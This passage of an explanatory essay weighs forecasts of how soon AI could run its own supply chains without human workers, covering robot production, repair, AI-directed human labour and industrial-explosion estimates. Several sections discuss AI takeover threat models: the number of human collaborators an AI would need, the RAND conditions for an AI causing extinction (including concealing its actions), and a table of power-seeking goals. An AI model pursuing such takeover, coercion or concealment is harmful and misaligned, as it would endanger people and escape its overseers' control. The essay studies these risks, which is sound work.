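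Brooks pointed to a list of everyday tasks that his colleague Benjie Holson considered beyond current robots, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Within a few months, the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and Holson has since set harder tasks. A demonstration can hide many failed attempts, but this one suggests that robots need less touch sensing for household tasks than Brooks believed.

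### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026) proposed a milestone that would settle much of this dispute. AI would be self-sufficient once AI systems and machines could maintain and expand themselves without human work. If a plague killed everyone, they could keep the power stations running, mine quartz, make new chips and repair the robots doing this work. Cotra thought it plausible that this would happen within five to ten years.

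Later that year, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debated the forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and driverless cars for years. Cotra considered self-sufficient AI more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate was 50 years, with less than a 10% chance of it happening within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of it never happening.

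They disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that humanoids mostly lack good brains, which better AI would supply. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind, and he worries about repair even more than about hands. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs within days. The number of robots that a given rate of production can support depends on how long each one lasts:

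robots in use = robots made per year × working life in years

If factories made a million humanoid robots a year, 10 million would eventually be in use if each lasted ten years, but only about 19,000 if each lasted a week. Mechanics could fix broken robots, but repair is among the hardest jobs to automate.

Some robots last much longer. Brooks writes that a Sawyer, a robot arm his former company sold to factories, had worked for 35,236 hours when its owner retired it in 2025, equivalent to about four years of nonstop work. But a Sawyer doesn't walk, and it has a simple gripper instead of fingers.

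Lee's caution also comes from seeing useful robots spread slowly. About six years before the debate, he visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches around a university campus. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still rare. He suspects that repairs, human helpers and thin profits slowed it down. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks notes that he first saw a talk in 1987 about a car driving itself on a motorway. Driverless taxis are still a tiny share of the cars in San Francisco. He thinks new technologies typically need more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the world's economy.

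These histories may be a poor guide if AI can do the engineering, because human engineers did it in all of them. When a reader suggested that AI was shortening such cycles, Brooks answered that people have made this mistake about every new technology. He thinks his own 2018 predictions have been a little too optimistic overall. But he admits he didn't foresee how fast SpaceX would increase launches of its Falcon 9 rocket. The total grew by 38% a year for eight years, which he calls a very high rate for any complex technology.

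Much of the gap between the two forecasts comes from the choice of growth rate. Suppose companies make 50,000 humanoids in 2026, roughly in line with the counts for the first half of the year. Annual production would then reach 100 million in about 11 years if it doubled every year, or in about 24 years if it grew 38% a year.

log(2,000) ÷ log(2) ≈ 11 years

log(2,000) ÷ log(1.38) ≈ 24 years

A wartime-style effort might speed up robot production. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in 2025 that a rich company with superintelligent AI would probably buy car factories and convert them to make robots. He expected such an AI to learn to control robots very quickly, and thought building enough of them would be the bigger bottleneck.

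### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Even a large number of reliable robots would need to know what to do. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because they would have lost what thousands of specialists knew, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

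Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this kind of work, because automating it is profitable. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

The first reply works only if the training happens while the specialists are still there and willing to share what they know. Unwritten knowledge is therefore much like private data, which an AI may be unable to get once people are alarmed. Trial and error would still be possible later, but it can be slow. An advanced chip takes about three months to make, so ten experiments that each depend on the last would take two and a half years. Extra copies of the AI could plan the experiments better and run several in parallel, but they couldn't speed up the manufacturing much.

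Lee accepts that AI may gather some of this knowledge as companies automate routine work. But he isn't sure that chip companies would gain much by automating the rest, since staff wages may not be what limits production. Cotra expects demand for AI chips to exceed TSMC's capacity within a year or two, which would make anything that helps build more factories very profitable.

### How many people would AI still need?

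Full self-sufficiency is a demanding standard, and AI could become dangerous well before reaching it. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. They disagree about a later stage, when millions of robots do most of the physical work. Cotra suggests that thousands of people might then be enough, while Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions.

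He expects robots to do 95 to 99% of many jobs and people to do the rest. About 3.6 billion people have jobs, so 1% of the world's work would still occupy 36 million people. An economy that served only AI could close most shops and schools, so it would need far fewer people. But to manage with 3,600, it would need machines to do all but a millionth of today's work.

The remaining jobs would also be far apart. A mine in Chile that needs a person only now and then still needs someone in the country. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about 4.2 workers on 40-hour weeks, so 10,000 mines, factories and power stations with one person each would need about 42,000 workers. Cotra's estimate of thousands of people seems too low unless AI can greatly simplify its supply chains or one technician can look after many sites.

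Cotra thinks the number of workers AI depends on matters because an AI that tried to take over would need their cooperation. Many could refuse if it needed a million, but if it needed only a few hundred, a small group of defectors or threatened people could be enough.

### AI-directed human labour

The people who remain might not need to be experts. Cotra describes unskilled workers who wear head cameras and earpieces, with an AI telling them what to do. Researchers call this AI-directed human labour. Lee expects it to be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with an AI running their whole society this way.

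If the technicians who maintain the shipping firm's 2,000 robots left, the AI could hire temporary workers and talk them through changing a battery. A worker who had never seen the robot could point a phone at it, and the AI could tell them which screw to turn. This would not work for every task, since some, such as welding a pipe, take practice as well as correct instructions.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages of an industrial explosion, meaning rapid growth of physical production once machines build more machines without human labour. The first stage is AI-directed labour, the second is robot factories that run without human workers, and the third is very small machines that build things from the atomic scale up.

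Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold.

| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Workers perform as well as the best do now | About 2 times |
| Firms organise work as well as the best do now | About 3 times |
| Office workers move to manual jobs | About 2 times |
| Combined | 12 times, which they round to about 10 |

This probably counts some gains twice. The best firms produce more partly because they employ better workers and own better machines, and advice through an earpiece can't provide the machines. Doubling the number of manual workers also won't double output if they have to share the same tools. If workers and machines matter equally and can replace each other moderately well (an elasticity of 1), output rises by only about 41%. And if AI closed just half the gap between average and top performance, the total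 gain would be roughly fourfold:

1.5 × 2 × 1.41 ≈ 4.2

Even a fourfold increase would be extraordinary, and it would require no new robots. But a great many people would have to consent to it, so this stage suits a company or government far better than an AI working against them.

### Machines that make machines

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that once robots can run factories alone, their number could double in about a year with today's physical technology. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. One of their two methods compares what factories produce each year with what the factories are worth. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. The note gives both figures in billions, but this must be a slip, because manufacturing is about a tenth of a US economy that produced roughly $26 trillion that year. It also prints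 the formula upside down. The right way up, it is

doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value added per year = 5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

The unit error doesn't affect the result, because only the ratio matters. Davidson and Hadshar then lower the estimate from two years to one or less, mainly because they expect AI to make factories two to four times as productive. Their appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of a few years.

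The calculation is very rough. The $5.4 trillion includes value added by factories that can't build robots, such as biscuit factories, and leaves out the mines, roads and power stations that factories depend on.

Binder includes the whole supply chain in his calculation of how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and all output were reinvested. He used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017.

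For a much smaller example, suppose an economy contains only robots and steel. Building a robot takes two tonnes of steel and 0.8 years of a robot's work, and each tonne of steel takes another 0.1 years of work to make. A new robot therefore takes one year of robot work in total. If every robot helps to make robots, the fleet doubles in a year. If only half of them do, the fleet grows by 50% a year and doubles in about 20 months.

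For the real US economy, Binder also gets a doubling time of about a year at full reinvestment and 20 months if people consume half the output. Construction delays lengthen the one-year figure, but it stays well under two years. In Part 3 of his longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if producers switch to methods that suit cheap machine labour.

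Binder and Forethought reach similar results, but these support each other less than they appear to, because Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought credit Binder with helping to suggest their first method. Both also assume machines that can do every necessary job, including their own repairs, which is the assumption Lee and Brooks doubt most. Someone who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder thought Binder's analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little information about how likely it is.

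Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best, as Binder acknowledges in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder and these economists are mostly answering different questions. He argues that a well-known low estimate came from assuming that AI would stay at its 2023 level for ten years, while his own assumes an AI that can do all human cognitive work.

Energy could slow growth further. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and an economy that also gave up coal and gas would double in closer to two years than one. Even that doubling time could be optimistic, because a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of battery storage would be far too little to make solar power reliable.

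Repeated doubling makes the number of machines an AI or company starts with less important than it looks. If the number doubles every year, starting with a hundredth as many machines puts it less than seven years behind. In one of Binder's simpler models, the economy doubles in about five years if 13% of output goes into building automated industry, and in about twelve if only 0.1% does. A late starter might not have that much time, though. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles annually, a two-year lead means four times the production.

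The third stage is the most speculative. Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate a limit on how fast complex machines could multiply. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. This shows that physics allows such fast doubling, but not that anyone can design a machine that does it or make that machine build chips. Lee notes that engineers can build aircraft but are far from being able to build a bird. Cotra thinks an AI much smarter than people might reach this stage sooner, perhaps with machines partly based on biology, and so become self-sufficient without millions of humanoid robots.

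### Different goals need different resources

Whether lacking a physical body stops an AI depends on what the AI is trying to do. A RAND team studied the most extreme goal, killing every human, and Michael Vermeer described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team considered nuclear war, disease and climate change, and found extinction extremely hard to achieve but not impossible. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive.

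The team concluded that an AI would need to do four things:

- adopt extinction as an objective
- gain control of the physical systems that create the threat
- persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- keep operating without people to support it

The last condition is close to self-sufficiency, because the AI would still have to find the survivors as society collapsed and the power stations and data centres it ran on lost their staff.

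Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that once people had permanently lost control, an AI could take as long as it liked to cause extinction. This is a fair objection to treating extinction as a single attack. But the AI would still need people to keep its machines running until robots could take over, so it would have to rule them in the meantime.

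Many other goals require neither physical control nor self-sufficiency. An AI that wanted to influence a government could leave the army, the power grid and the tax office under human control, and would benefit from all of them working normally. The table gives rough judgements for several goals.

| Goal | Must the AI control machines? | Must it survive without people? | What is most likely to stop it |
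|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from markets | No | No | Competition and limits on trading |
| Influence a government | No | No | Officials' distrust |
| Do severe damage once | Sometimes, briefly | No | Lack of access to a critical system |
| Rule a country for years | Yes, or people who use force for it | No | Refusal and resistance |
| Cause human extinction | Yes | Yes, at least for a time | Lack of self-sufficient machinery |

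None of the first three goals requires a robot workforce, so an AI could gain a great deal of power while its robots were still poor at manual tasks such as folding shirts.

### Amodei's middle position

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks how much extra intelligence would help with a task, much as economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker or field. He calls the answer the "marginal returns to intelligence". These returns are high when poor thinking limits the task and low when something else does.

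He lists five things that can hold a task back: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, problems too complex or chaotic to predict, constraints from people and their laws, and the laws of physics. A thousand more copies of the shipping firm's AI might find a better route across the Pacific, but the ship would still take about two weeks.

Amodei expects these limits to matter a lot at first, and then less as AI finds ways around them. For example, AI might replace a slow experiment with a faster one that answers the same question. He predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold speed-up. That is large, but far smaller than the increase in the amount of thinking.

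Amodei's position fits most of the evidence on both sides. Physical action is the tighter constraint today on anything that requires building, carrying or repairing, because AI companies can already run far more digital workers than there are capable robots for them to direct. Compute is often the tighter constraint on AI research and other work done on a screen. But Amodei doesn't say exactly how long AI will take to get around the physical limits, which is what Cotra and Lee disagree about.

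### What to watch

Lee and Cotra largely agree on the evidence that would change their minds. Lee would watch how many humanoid robots companies make, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in their number would suggest to him that he was wrong, even if they weren't very good. If companies instead keep buying specialised machines and paying people to do the last 1% of the work, he would expect AI to keep depending on people for a long time.

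Humanoid robot shipments seem to have risen sharply in 2026, so Lee's warning sign may already be appearing, though the counts disagree and many early buyers were researchers. The average hours the robots work between repairs would be more informative than another shipment total.

Cotra would like to see a graph of how fast robot hands are improving, and would push her forecast back if general-purpose robotics stagnated for the next few years. Researchers could test whether a robot's controller or its hardware is the problem by having a person and an AI control the same robot on the same task. If the person did much better, Cotra and Binder would be right that the robot mainly needs a better controller. If both failed, Brooks's case would be stronger, especially if giving the robot a sense of touch then helped the person.

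Cotra also wants somebody to map the supply chain that keeps AI running, from the mines to TSMC's factories, and record which steps people still perform. Repeating the survey every year would show how quickly the number of people AI needs is falling, and whether it is falling toward millions or thousands.
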